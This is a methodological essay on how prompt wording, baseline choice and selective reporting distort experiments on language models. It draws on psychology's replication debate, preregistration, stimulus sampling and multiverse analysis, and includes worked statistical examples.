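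Vaccaro argues that experiments on language models are unusually vulnerable to false findings because researchers have many choices and can test each one quickly and cheaply. Researchers who study people also have many choices, but each extra attempt takes money and time. For Engel and Rand, a second neutral description would have meant recruiting about 100 more players at each payoff level. Standard machine learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring leave fewer choices. With a language model and a custom prompt, a researcher can try another version in seconds for a few cents, and the discarded attempts don't appear in the paper.

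Vaccaro argues that researchers have the opportunity to try different versions of a prompt until one works, but doesn't measure how often they do. This can't be determined from the published record either, because the failed attempts are missing from it.

### Four prompts for the same tweets

It is possible to check how far the choice of prompt moves a result when the right answer is known. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open models label 280 tweets as against abortion, in favour of it or neither. According to the dataset's reference labels, 67.5% were against. Each model labelled the tweets under four system messages. The "neutral" one contained only the task. The "safety" one described a responsible assistant committed to fairness and avoiding harm. The "depersonalised" one described a text-classification function, and the last allowed brief reasoning before the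 label. These are the shares that each model labelled as against:

| Model | Neutral | Safety | Depersonalised | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.9% | 37.1% | 38.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 46.1% | 47.1% | 40.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 27.9% | 25.0% | 28.2% | 29.6% |

With Mistral-7B, the estimated share of tweets opposing abortion ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the prompt, a difference of 47 tweets. Only the prompt that allowed reasoning would have led a researcher to report that most of the tweets opposed abortion. Kotte considers both the safety prompt and the reasoning prompt plausible choices.

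For every model, at least one other prompt came closer to the reference labels than the neutral prompt did. The effect of a prompt also varied by model. Reasoning improved Mistral-7B's estimate by raising it 10 points, but made Qwen2.5-7B's worse by lowering it 3 points. All 12 estimates were too low, so averaging each model's estimates across prompts would also have given a figure that was too low. Mistral-7B's four estimates, for example, average 43.3%.

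Their standard deviation is 7.7 points, close to the 8 points in the worked example above. For the other two models it is under 3 points, so how much selection distorts the results depends heavily on the model. The reasoning prompt also changes more than wording, because it lets the model reason through each tweet. Kotte tested one topic and only small models, so the figures can't be applied to the larger models that many researchers use.

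### How researchers justify their prompts

When several prompts are plausible, researchers should explain why they chose the one they used. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined how researchers do this. They searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27, containing 50 measurement tasks, in which researchers prompted a language model to measure a social concept, such as the sentiment or ideology of a text. The researchers in those papers justified their prompts in three main ways.

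Some researchers based their prompts on the guidelines written for human annotators. This makes the model's task comparable to the human one, but a model may respond to features of the text that people ignore. Others reused a prompt or technique from earlier work, which may not suit a different task or dataset. Still others tried several prompts and kept the best, but this shows only that the prompt beat the few alternatives they thought of.

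The first two justifications have close counterparts in framing experiments. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took their baseline from questions written for human voters, and many studies reuse the disease problem because it is famous. The third is harder to transfer. In eight of the 27 papers, researchers refined their prompts by informal trial and error against reference data such as human labels, which gave them a target other than their own hypothesis. Nobody has reference labels for a model's unframed view, so a researcher who adjusts a neutral prompt until the answers "look right" can judge them only against expectations.

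Choosing a prompt because its total matches the known correct share can still mislead, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Kotte found that Zephyr-7B, with the neutral prompt, labelled 43.0% of another set of tweets as hate speech, exactly the correct share, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others.

Reporting was also patchy. Of the 27 papers, 22 gave the prompt and 26 named the model, but only 11 stated how the software chose among the model's likely words, 10 explained how they handled refusals and similar replies, and four described how they extracted an answer from the text. Desai and colleagues mostly excluded studies of models' own behaviour, so reporting in framing experiments may be better or worse than this.

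### The dispute over preregistration

Psychologists responded to researcher degrees of freedom partly with preregistration, which fixes the hypotheses and analysis in advance. Vaccaro wants the same for experiments on AI agents. Some researchers doubt that it would achieve much.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), who use language models as cheap stand-ins for people in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, object to preregistering such experiments. Vaccaro quotes them as writing that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". High costs limit how many versions of a human experiment researchers can try, and preregistration does little without that limit. Horton and colleagues rely on repetition instead. After asking GPT-4 whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels following a storm, they repeated the test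 in ten other languages, with ten alternative scenarios, and with ten more that GPT-4 had written to draw different answers.

Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more necessary when research is cheap, because it restores a limit that expense used to impose. Vaccaro's example is meta-analysis, which combines published results. Reanalysing those results costs almost nothing, yet registries for such reviews now have wide support.

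Both sides have a point, because they have different uses in mind. Horton and colleagues treat their simulations as a source of ideas to be confirmed later with human subjects, so a false lead wastes some money but is eventually discarded. In a framing experiment the model's behaviour is the finding, so no later human study will correct a false result, and Vaccaro's case for a commitment is much stronger. The reply about friction is weaker, because registration doesn't stop anyone from trying 20 prompts and then registering the best one. Doing the same with human subjects would mean paying for the whole experiment twice.

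*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* makes this weakness its starting point.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers preregister their analysis for a model that hasn't been released yet. Researchers can run a released model at any time and revise their analysis, but they can't try out prompts on a model that isn't available. The method can't support claims about a model already in use, and a researcher could still tune prompts on the current model and hope the next one behaves the same way.

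To counter secret searching, Vaccaro proposes a registration form on which researchers disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped their hypothesis. They must also confirm that data collection has not begun. A dishonest researcher could lie on the form, at the risk of exposure, but this matters less if Gelman and Loken are right that most of the trouble comes from honest people who don't notice their own choices. Having to report those choices makes them harder to overlook.

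Critics also object that any single registered prompt is arbitrary, and the arithmetic supports them. The five neutral wordings have a standard deviation of 8 points. If the researcher picks the one furthest from the frame, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the baseline is 10.7 points. If the researcher registers one at random before seeing any answers, the error is still 8 points. Registration removes the bias towards the hypothesis, so errors from different studies would tend to cancel out, but it makes any one study only a little more accurate. Averaging all five wordings would reduce the typical error to 3.6 points. The best reply is Vaccaro's, which accepts the objection and suggests registering a set of prompts instead of one, with a rule for combining the results.

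Others prefer to rely on the machine learning custom of publishing code, which lets anyone rerun the experiment. Vaccaro answers that published code reproduces the final version but doesn't show the earlier ones. Simmons and colleagues made a similar point about psychology, where a team that omits a condition from its paper can also omit it from the shared data. Openness still helps more here than in psychology, because a sceptical reader who has the prompts can write another neutral wording and test it the same afternoon, if the model is still available.

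### What registering a baseline would require

A registration for a framing experiment should specify the exact text of the neutral prompt and the other details readers need about the baseline. On Vaccaro's form, researchers also state their main statistical test. They should add which comparisons will use the baseline, because otherwise they could still drop one of three conditions.

The registration should report the rejected wordings as well as the chosen one. If a team wrote five neutral wordings, it should include all five, the reason for rejecting four, and any answers the team had already collected. Simmons and colleagues recommend using the word "only" in such disclosures, as in a statement that participants were in one of only three conditions. A sentence such as "we wrote only five neutral prompts and ran only two" would commit the team to a claim that is either true or false.

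Researchers can prevent some of this selection by settling on the neutral wording before running either frame, because they can't then choose the wording whose answers are furthest from the framed ones. Chalkidis did something close to this by replacing the most suggestive phrases before testing any model's answers. This helps less if earlier studies have already shown roughly where the framed answers will fall.

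Vaccaro allows changes that depend on pilot results if the researcher states the rule in advance. For instance, a team could register that it will switch to its second neutral wording if the model refuses the first in more than 10% of pilot runs. The team could not then switch because the first wording produced an inconvenient share.

Preregistering the wording does not make it neutral. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about a different kind of study, warns that preregistration does not guarantee construct validity (that a study measures what it is meant to measure). Macmillan-Scott and colleagues preregistered their experiment, but that could not rule out a slant in their survey questions.

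## What the replication debate in social psychology shows about test materials

A research team that registers its neutral prompts in advance cannot pick the most convenient one afterwards, but its result may still depend on how it worded them. Social psychologists have argued over a similar problem ever since many of their published findings failed to replicate in other laboratories. They disagreed about whether the fault lay with the findings or with the materials used to test them.

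### How often the findings came back

In a direct replication, researchers repeat a study with the same materials and procedure. In a conceptual replication, they test the same idea with new ones. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials when it could get them. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications, and the replication effects were half as large on average. Researcher degrees of freedom, the choices researchers make when collecting and analyzing data, could account for some of that drop.

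Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem replicated, but with a smaller framing effect. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), better known as Many Labs, tested 13 published effects on 36 groups of participants, 11 of them outside the United States. The framing effect was originally 1.13 standard deviations. In the pooled data from 6,271 people it was 0.60 (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67). If the gain and loss groups were equal in size, that is a gap of at most 29 percentage points between their choices, compared with 50 in 1981. The effect was significant in 86% of the samples, and its size varied among them no more than chance would predict.

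The project also repeated Rugg's question about allowing or forbidding speeches against democracy. The effect was 1.96 standard deviations, three times the original 0.65.

Many Labs therefore gives good evidence that the disease problem produces a framing effect in many groups of people. It can't show how much the effect depends on the text, because every group read the same one, apart from translation and the name of the country. It also can't show why the effect was smaller than in 1981. Klein and colleagues had removed the word "Asian" from "an unusual Asian disease" and moved the experiment from paper to computers, more than 30 years had passed, and the original estimate may have been too high.

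### Whether old materials keep their meaning

Two of the 13 effects did not replicate at all. In one of the original studies, Americans who had looked at photographs containing an American flag gave more conservative answers to political questions than those who had seen the same photographs without flags. The effect was 0.50 standard deviations in the original study and 0.03 in the new American samples.

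Ferguson, Carter and Hassin (2014), who ran the original study, accepted the result but disputed what it meant. They collected their data in 2009, shortly after Barack Obama became president. They argued that Americans may have associated the flag with different things by 2013. They therefore considered the new study a conceptual replication, even though it used the same photographs.

Schwarz and Strack (2014), in *Does Merely Going Through the Same Moves Make for a "Direct" Replication?*, made a similar argument about a survey question on television viewing. In their 1983 experiment, Germans reported how much they watched on one of two scales. The low scale ended at "more than 2½ hours" a day, and the high scale began at "up to 2½ hours". People reported more viewing on the high scale, apparently because they took the middle of the scale to be normal. The scales suited Germans, who watched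 slightly more than two hours a day on average. By 2013 the American average was over five hours, so in a replication both scales would have looked low to most Americans. Schwarz and Strack called such a replication technically but not psychologically equivalent to the original.

Strack and Wolfgang Stroebe had made the general case in *The Alleged Crisis and the Illusion of Exact Replication* (2014). Van Bavel and colleagues took a related position in 2016. Agee, Fourtassi and Monfils cite them in *Social context as a source of variability in the psychological sciences* (2025) for the point that differences in methods, laboratories and participants may explain some failed replications. Some researchers go further and prefer conceptual replications. According to *Kinds of Replication*, they think an idea is better supported if it holds up across different situations than if it holds up repeatedly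 in the same one.

The opposing side objects that researchers usually propose hidden moderators after seeing the result. A hidden moderator is an unrecognised condition that determines whether an effect appears or how strong it is. Since no two studies are the same in every respect, a researcher whose finding fails to replicate can always suggest one. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* notes that researchers have often explained failures this way with little direct evidence. Its authors still have some sympathy for the explanation, because minor changes to the materials, such as how varied the examples were, altered the strength of an effect in one of their own replications.

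Conceptual replications have the same weakness. Simmons and colleagues criticised them because any change of procedure gives the original researchers a reason to dismiss a null result.

The two disputed effects gave the critics some support. In their reply to the commentaries, Klein and colleagues reported a television effect of 0.51 standard deviations, compared with 0.50 in the original study, even with the supposedly outdated scales. Most of their participants were students, who watch less television than other Americans, so the old scales may have suited them. Schwarz and Strack had at least raised their concern before the data came in. For the flag study, the moderators that the original researchers suggested explained less than 0.1% of the variation in answers.

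### Reworded prompts and updated models

Suppose one team finds a framing effect with prompts that say people are "saved" or "die", and a second team finds none with "survive" and "lose their lives". The first team can answer that the new wording has different implications. It may be right, since a single word such as "exactly" can change how people read the disease problem. But if the first team can dismiss every failed rewording this way, no result can count against its claim.

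The team can avoid this by stating in advance which changes the effect should survive. A claim that a model is sensitive to gains and losses should hold with other verbs and other scenarios. A claim about the word "die" need not, but the paper's title should then specify that word. A finding can also fail without any dispute over new wording, as the gender effects in MedPerturb did when Yang and colleagues compared them with paraphrases.

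Updating a model creates the opposite problem, because the prompt stays the same but the model changes. The newer model may have different default instructions, or its training data may include the paper that reported the effect. Bard, for instance, chose opposite programmes in Talboy and Fuller's first test but not when they repeated it five months later. Sending an old prompt to a new model is a direct replication only in Schwarz and Strack's technical sense.

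Schwarz and Strack had suggested separating the two explanations for the television study by testing both the 1983 scales and a pair adjusted to current viewing. A framing experiment can go further by running the old and new wordings on both the old and new models. If the old model shows an effect of 40 points with either wording and the new model shows 5 points with either, the model has changed. If both models show an effect of 40 points with the old wording and 5 with the new, the wording is responsible.

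Psychologists can't test the Americans of 2009 again. *Replication and the Establishment of Scientific Truth* treats this as a basic limit on psychology and compares it to football, where two matches in the same stadium are never the same social event. Researchers can come much closer to repeating an experiment exactly if they have a stored copy of an open-weight model. They can retest an old version of a closed model only until the developer withdraws it.

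### Fifteen teams and five questions

Many Labs kept the materials constant and varied the participants. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), Landy, Jia and colleagues varied the materials instead. They took five research questions, each with one unpublished supporting study, and recruited 15 teams to design new studies. The teams received each question without the predicted answer. Up to 13 teams worked on each question, which produced 64 sets of materials including the originals. The coordinators then randomly assigned participants to the different versions, in two samples of about 7,500 people each.

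Because participants came from the same pool, differences between the versions had to come from the materials or from chance, and chance explained no more than a quarter of the variation for any question. In the first sample, different materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions for four of the five questions. In the second, they did so for three. The results for the first sample, in standard deviations except where marked, were:

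| Prediction | Average effect | Estimated spread of true effects across materials |
|---|---|---|
| People admit to automatic prejudice | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Extreme first offers reduce trust | 1.04 | 0.78 |
| People praise those who work without needing the money | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Breaking a league's drug rules seems worse than breaking the law | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| People who judge by moral rules are happier | 0.06 (correlation) | 0.1 (correlation) |

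The spread is the standard deviation of the effects across sets of materials, after removing sampling error. Because of this spread, a prediction can be right on average and still be wrong for some sets. If the true effects for needless work follow a normal distribution, about one set of materials in seven would lead people to think less of someone who keeps working.

Landy and colleagues reproduced all five original findings in direct replications, which used the original materials. In conceptual replications, which used new materials, they found support across both samples for only two of the five predictions, those about extreme offers and needless work.

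The original questionnaire on prejudice asked people whether they "sometimes" had prejudiced feelings that they did not necessarily agree with, and most said they did. Other teams' questions did not get the same overall agreement. Landy and colleagues suspect that softening phrases such as "sometimes" and "at times" had made it easy to say yes to the original questions. A researcher who repeated them on larger samples would have become more certain of a result that depended on those particular questions.

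The spread did not come from a few incompetent teams. Knowing which team designed the materials did not help predict the size of the effects, and leaving out the 18 sets that outside reviewers considered least informative barely changed the conclusions. The spread was also partly predictable. When 141 researchers read the materials and forecast the results, they did better than chance even at telling apart different studies of the same question.

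When the second sample received the same 64 sets of materials, the effects correlated at 0.92 with those from the first, though many were smaller. Together with Many Labs, this suggests that changing the materials can matter much more than changing the participants. A reworded prompt would change results less than this comparison implies, because Landy's teams wrote whole studies with their own scenarios and measures. But the teams could use only short online questionnaires, which kept their designs more alike than they might otherwise have been.

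### Treating prompt pairs as a sample

Monin and Oppenheimer, in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling* (2014), drew a similar lesson from the successful replication of their own effect. They had asked people to imagine a man in a casino rolling three dice. People who pictured three sixes thought he had been playing for longer than people who pictured two sixes and a three did. Many Labs found the effect in 30 of 36 samples, but every sample used the same dice and casino scenario. Monin and Oppenheimer were more impressed by an earlier study of theirs that used 16 situations in a single laboratory. The effect was missing in some situations but appeared overall.

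Stimulus sampling means testing a claim on many materials and treating them as a sample of all those the researcher could have used. The psychologist Herbert Clark argued for it in 1973, criticizing researchers who tested a few words and drew conclusions about language in general. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) showed how social psychologists could include the variation between stimuli in their statistical tests. Tal Yarkoni argued in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) that psychologists' verbal claims are routinely much broader than their statistics can support, partly because their tests leave out this variation.

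The error from using too few prompts is easy to calculate. Suppose a researcher writes *P* pairs of prompts, each with a gain and a loss version, and collects *n* answers to every prompt. The true framing effect varies across pairs with standard deviation *s*_d. Each answer is scored 1 if the model picks the sure option and 0 otherwise, so its variance, *s*², is at most 0.25.

The measured share for one prompt has a sampling variance of *s*²/*n*. A pair has two prompts, so the gap between them has a sampling variance of 2*s*²/*n*. The pair's own true effect also differs from the average by a random amount with variance *s*_d². Adding the two variances gives the total for one pair, and averaging over *P* independent pairs divides it by *P*:

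standard error = √[(*s*_d² + 2*s*²/*n*) / *P*]

Take *s*_d = 0.20 and *s*² = 0.25. The following designs all use 1,000 gain answers and 1,000 loss answers:

| Prompt pairs | Answers per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.092 |
| 25 | 40 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.030 |

A researcher with one pair would normally report a standard error of 0.022, because a single pair gives no information about *s*_d and the usual formula leaves it out. That implies a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, but the real margin for the average framing effect is about 39. With 25 pairs and the same number of answers, the real margin falls to about 9. Spreading a fixed number of answers over more pairs doesn't increase the sampling error, since 2*s*²/(*nP*) depends only on the total number of answers.

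The assumed value of 0.20 is not especially large. When a model is evenly split, a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.5, so 0.20 is equivalent to 0.4 standard deviations. For the first four of Landy's questions, the spread across materials ranged from 0.20 to 0.78. A researcher with several pairs doesn't need to assume a value, because the standard deviation of the measured gaps divided by √*P* already includes both sources of error.

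The smaller figure of 0.022 is correct for a claim about one pair. If a hospital plans to use one fixed prompt and wants to know whether a specific change would alter the model's advice, other prompts are irrelevant. Most framing papers make a broader claim.

### Prompts are written, not drawn at random

The formula treats the pairs as random draws from a population, but an obvious objection is that a researcher wrote them. There is no list of all possible gain and loss prompts, so it is unclear what population the average is supposed to describe.

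This is a fair criticism of the precise figures, but it doesn't justify going back to a single pair. Psychologists rarely draw their participants at random either. They recruit students or paid online workers, but they still wouldn't test one person a thousand times and report the result as a fact about people. Leaving *s*_d out of the calculation means assuming it is zero, which is much harder to defend than assuming the prompts are roughly like a sample.

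A more damaging version of the objection is that prompts by the same writer are not independent. If a fifth of the variance between pairs comes from the writer's habits, such as a taste for medical scenarios or dramatic verbs, then twenty-five pairs by one writer have a standard error of 0.099, about twice the figure in the table. Adding more pairs by that writer cannot bring it below 0.089, but using five writers with five pairs each would reduce it to 0.058. Having a language model write all the pairs leaves the same problem, because its prompts also share patterns.

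For some questions, researchers can draw prompts at random from logs of real conversations, such as those Chalkidis used, and the sample will represent what those users typed. But users seldom ask the same thing in both a gain and a loss version, so someone still has to write the other half of each pair.

Stimulus sampling can make a baseline less dependent on one odd prompt, but it can't correct a slant that all the prompts share. If the neutral sentence in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark works as a mild gain frame, for example, using it in 25 scenarios repeats the slant 25 times and produces a biased estimate with a small standard error.

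Monin and Oppenheimer also point out a practical obstacle to using more scenarios. A researcher who moves from one to four still has too few to treat as a random sample, and reviewers may demand to know why the effect is stronger in some than in others. They suggest that journals should tolerate unexplained variation. They give about 30 scenarios as an example of a large enough set. Testing that many was expensive with human participants but costs very little with a language model.

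### Moral preferences that followed the labels

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) replicated a study by Takemoto in which language models chose what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. Each scenario described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", in which different people or animals died. Takemoto had used the models' choices to calculate how much they favoured humans over pets, young people over old, and so on.

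Oh and Demberg first repeated the test on LLaMa2-7B-chat with the original prompt and 50,000 scenarios. The results were almost identical to Takemoto's, so the direct replication succeeded. When they then replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the model's preferences reversed.

Two faults had combined to produce this. With the new labels, the model chose (B) almost every time it gave a valid answer. Takemoto's software had also put the option favouring the larger group first in 75% of the scenarios that compared a larger group with a smaller one. A model that always picked the first option would therefore seem to favour larger groups 75% of the time, and one that always picked the second would seem to favour them 25% of the time, even though neither model's choices depended on how many lives were at stake.

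The labels were what psychologists call a hidden moderator, but Oh and Demberg could find them by changing one feature at a time. They then generated new scenarios in which each kind of option was equally likely to come first, and tested four open models with 16 versions of the prompt that differed in labels, order, punctuation and minor wording.

| Model | Answers changed by relabelling | Same answer with all 16 versions |
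|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B-chat | 53.2% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.3% | 0.01% |
| LLaMa3-8B-Instruct | 36.4% | 1.3% |
| LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct | 19.8% | 12.6% |

A model guessing at random would change half its answers after relabelling, so the oldest model did no better than guessing. The largest model was considerably more consistent, especially about saving more lives and saving humans over pets.

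Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence against Takemoto's figures. They sampled at temperature 0.6, and their comparison has no exact repeats of the original prompt, so chance accounts for an unknown share of the changes. A model could also have a real but mild preference that a strong bias toward one label overrides. When the choice was between killing people and sparing them, the models mostly chose correctly whatever the format. All four models are old and small by current standards, so these rates shouldn't be applied to newer models without testing.

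## Running every defensible baseline in a multiverse analysis

Oh and Demberg found the effect of answer labels by running 16 versions of one prompt. A multiverse analysis extends this approach to a whole study. The researcher lists every choice that had a reasonable alternative, runs every combination of the options (each called a specification) and reports all the results. In a framing experiment, the researcher can therefore include every defensible neutral baseline instead of having to pick one.

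### From one result to 210

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalysed the two studies by Durante and colleagues that Gelman and Loken had used as an example of forking paths. Durante and colleagues had reported that fertility shifted the religious and political views of single women and women in relationships in opposite directions.

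Steegen et al. first listed the choices that turned the raw answers into data: five ways to decide which days of the cycle count as fertile, three ways to estimate the date of the next period, three ways to decide who counts as single, three rules for irregular cycles, and two rules for women who were unsure of their dates. Where possible, they took the alternatives from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, who therefore had little reason to object to them. The options give 270 combinations for the second study. Steegen et al. removed 60 that were inconsistent, such as those that excluded women by one measure of cycle length but dated their next period by another, which left 210. The same procedure left 120 for the first study.

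They ran the original statistical test on every version of the data:

| Outcome | Original p-value | Specifications with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first study | 0.012 | 6% |
| Religiosity, second study | 0.004 | 42% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 57% |

The first result almost disappears. For the others, the pattern of p-values across specifications is informative, and Steegen et al. displayed it as a grid with one cell per specification. The effect on social attitudes was nearly always significant when women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single, and never significant when they counted as in a relationship. The questionnaire's answer option could cover both groups. Steegen et al. recommend fixing such faults, which they call deflating the multiverse. A clearer question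 would have left 70 specifications instead of 210.

### The specification curve and its test

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a similar method in *Specification Curve* (2015) and published a revised version as *Specification curve analysis* (2020). They plot every estimate from smallest to largest and mark below each one the choices that produced it. They also test all the results together.

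One of their examples is a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They identified 1,728 reasonable specifications, leaving out any they considered invalid or redundant. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and 1,704 of them had the predicted sign. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because all the specifications use the same hurricanes and would tend to agree even if names had no effect.

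To allow for this, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. In the real data, 37 specifications were significant, and 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets had at least that many (p = 0.85). By contrast, the finding that employers call back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names was significant in 85 of 90 specifications, a count the shuffled datasets almost never reached (p < 0.002).

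A researcher with many pairs of prompts could run this test on a framing effect by randomly swapping the gain and loss labels within each pair. With only one pair, shuffling individual answers would ignore variation between prompts. Either way, the test can't show which wording is neutral.

### Anchoring in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro applied the idea to language models in a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of a number seen beforehand to pull an estimate towards it. For example, people who first consider whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres usually give a higher estimate than people who first consider 500. The usual index of anchoring divides the difference between the two groups' estimates by the difference between the two anchors. It is 0 if the anchors have no effect and 1 if the estimates are as far apart as the anchors. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

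The simulation combined nine models, three system prompt conditions (a human-like persona, an incentive and no system prompt), three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes 2,430 specifications. The index ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could select three models from different companies, all with human-like anchoring, and present them as a robustness check.

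The range is good evidence that selective reporting could support almost any conclusion. It is weaker evidence that anchoring in models is unstable, because most of these choices change what is being tested. If a number pulls estimates toward it in a direct comparison but not when mentioned in passing, that difference is a finding about anchoring, and so is a difference between models. Only the outlier rule varies the analysis of the same answers, so the 2,430 results come from 1,215 experimental conditions. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor.

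### Thirty ways to ask for a political opinion

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, used a smaller set of variations to measure political bias. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and presented each one in its original wording, reworded, and rewritten to express the opposing view. They combined each wording with ten prefix options, including "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and no prefix, to make 30 prompts per statement. Running each prompt three times on each of 11 models produced 88,110 answers.

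Let *R* be the share of right-wing statements a model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, and *L* the same for left-wing statements. The bias score is:

bias = (*R* − *L*) / 2

It runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores zero, unlike on POLI-SHIFT's premise measure.

No model was clearly right-wing. Models trained to follow instructions were further left than their base versions across the prefixes. GPT-4 was close to the centre and GPT-3.5 well to the left, though GPT-3.5 looked more biased on the Political Compass Test than on the academic survey. The base models averaged close to zero, but whether they leaned left or right could depend on the prefix. One Llama 2 base model was moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond". In eight of the 11 models, asking for a number from 1 to 5 gave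 results far from the average of the other prefixes.

Faulborn and colleagues called the version with no prefix the baseline and included it to avoid steering the model. In ten of the 11 models, the score with no prefix was far from the average score for the other prefixes, and the direction of the difference varied. Leaving the prefix out therefore doesn't reliably produce a typical answer. This doesn't show that an empty prefix is unusually distorting, since other single prefixes may be just as far from the average.

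The average isn't clearly neutral either. Two of the prefixes ask whether the statement is true, not whether the model agrees with it. An automatic classifier labelled the free-text answers, and the researchers discarded about a third of the data because the classifier was unsure. All the models are several generations old. The leftward shift after instruction training is the most robust finding, since it doesn't depend on choosing one of the prefixes.

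### Twenty-four results for one framing claim

Suppose a researcher gives a model the disease problem and claims that the loss wording affects its choices more than the gain wording does. The researcher has four defensible baselines. One states both outcomes with survivors first, another states both with deaths first, a third puts the numbers in a table, and a fourth adapts a real user's question.

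The model can answer with a letter, with a letter and a reason, or in open text. The researcher can drop refusals or count them in the total. Four baselines, three answer formats and two refusal rules make 24 specifications. Each specification's result is the loss wording's part of the framing effect minus the gain wording's part, so a positive result supports the claim that loss wording has the larger effect. For instance, with letter-only answers and refusals dropped, the model chooses the sure option 80% of the time under gain wording, 40% under loss wording and 72% under the baseline that mentions survivors first. The loss wording's part is 72 − 40 = 32 percentage points and the gain wording's part is 80 − 72 = 8, so the result is +24.

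| Format and refusal rule | Framing effect | Survivors first | Deaths first | Table | User's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, dropped | 40 | +24 | −16 | +4 | +12 |
| Letter, counted | 40 | +22 | −18 | +2 | +10 |
| Letter and reason, dropped | 36 | +22 | −18 | +2 | +10 |
| Letter and reason, counted | 36 | +18 | −22 | −2 | +6 |
| Open text, dropped | 26 | +18 | −22 | −2 | +6 |
| Open text, counted | 26 | −2 | −36 | −18 | −12 |

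The claim holds in 13 of the 24 specifications. A researcher who reported only one could publish a 24-point advantage for the loss wording or a 36-point advantage for the gain wording.

Other conclusions are much more robust. The framing effect is at least 26 points in every row, though the baseline cancels out of it, so the 24 specifications provide only six tests of this result. The share choosing the sure option is above the baseline under gain wording in all 24 specifications, and below it under loss wording in 23. The exception is in the bottom row, where refusals lower the deaths-first baseline to below the share under loss wording.

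To find out which choice drives the variation, the researcher can change one choice at a time and keep the others fixed. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, turned this into a general method called DECIDE. It groups specifications that differ in only one choice, measures the spread within each group and summarises the spreads. Their main version uses the variance and the mean, but the method allows other measures. With the range as the measure of spread, the invented results give:

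| Choice | Average range | Largest range |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.0 | 40 |
| Answer format | 13.5 | 24 |
| Refusal rule | 7.7 | 20 |

The baseline matters most by a wide margin, although the comparison slightly favors it because a range over four options tends to be wider than a range over two. The refusal rule moves the result by 14 to 20 points with open text, although its effect looks minor on average. With letter-only answers it moves the result by only 2 points, so a researcher who collects only letters can almost ignore it.

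Such interactions are common enough to make simpler methods misleading. Many researchers fit a regression that predicts the result from the choices and read each coefficient as that choice's importance. When Rewolinski and colleagues did this for the hurricane data, the regression explained only about half of the variation. It also ranked the decision to take the logarithm of storm damage last out of seven. DECIDE ranked it third, because taking the logarithm had little effect on the estimates on average but a large effect in combination with other choices.

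The ranking of decisions also depends on how their effects are summarized. In one synthetic example, a decision had no effect in over 98% of comparisons but caused a collapse in the rest. It ranked last of 12 decisions by average effect and first by largest effect. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to use might care more about the ranking by largest effect.

### Which choices belong together

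Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that a large multiverse can hide a real effect. If a study has five decisions with two options each, and one option is better for each decision, only one specification in 32 makes all the better choices. With three options per decision, only one in 243 does. The results from the other specifications then obscure the better ones, and the analysis looks authoritative because it is so large.

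They showed this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation raised depression by 0.20 standard deviations. Combining 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of adjustments and four outlier rules gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimated effect was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were significant, some in the wrong direction. Half of all the specifications adjusted for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression caused in the simulation. Adjusting for something that two variables both cause distorts the estimated relation between them, so these specifications tended to give negative effects.

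Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore want researchers to sort their decisions before combining them. Options belong in one multiverse if there are good reasons to think they measure the same thing about equally well and estimate the same effect with similar precision. If one option is clearly better, the researcher should use it. If the options probably differ but nobody knows which is better, the researcher should analyse them separately and treat the results as exploratory. Applying these rules to the simulated study replaced the 1,216 specifications with two sets of six, one with the adjustment for fatigue and one without.

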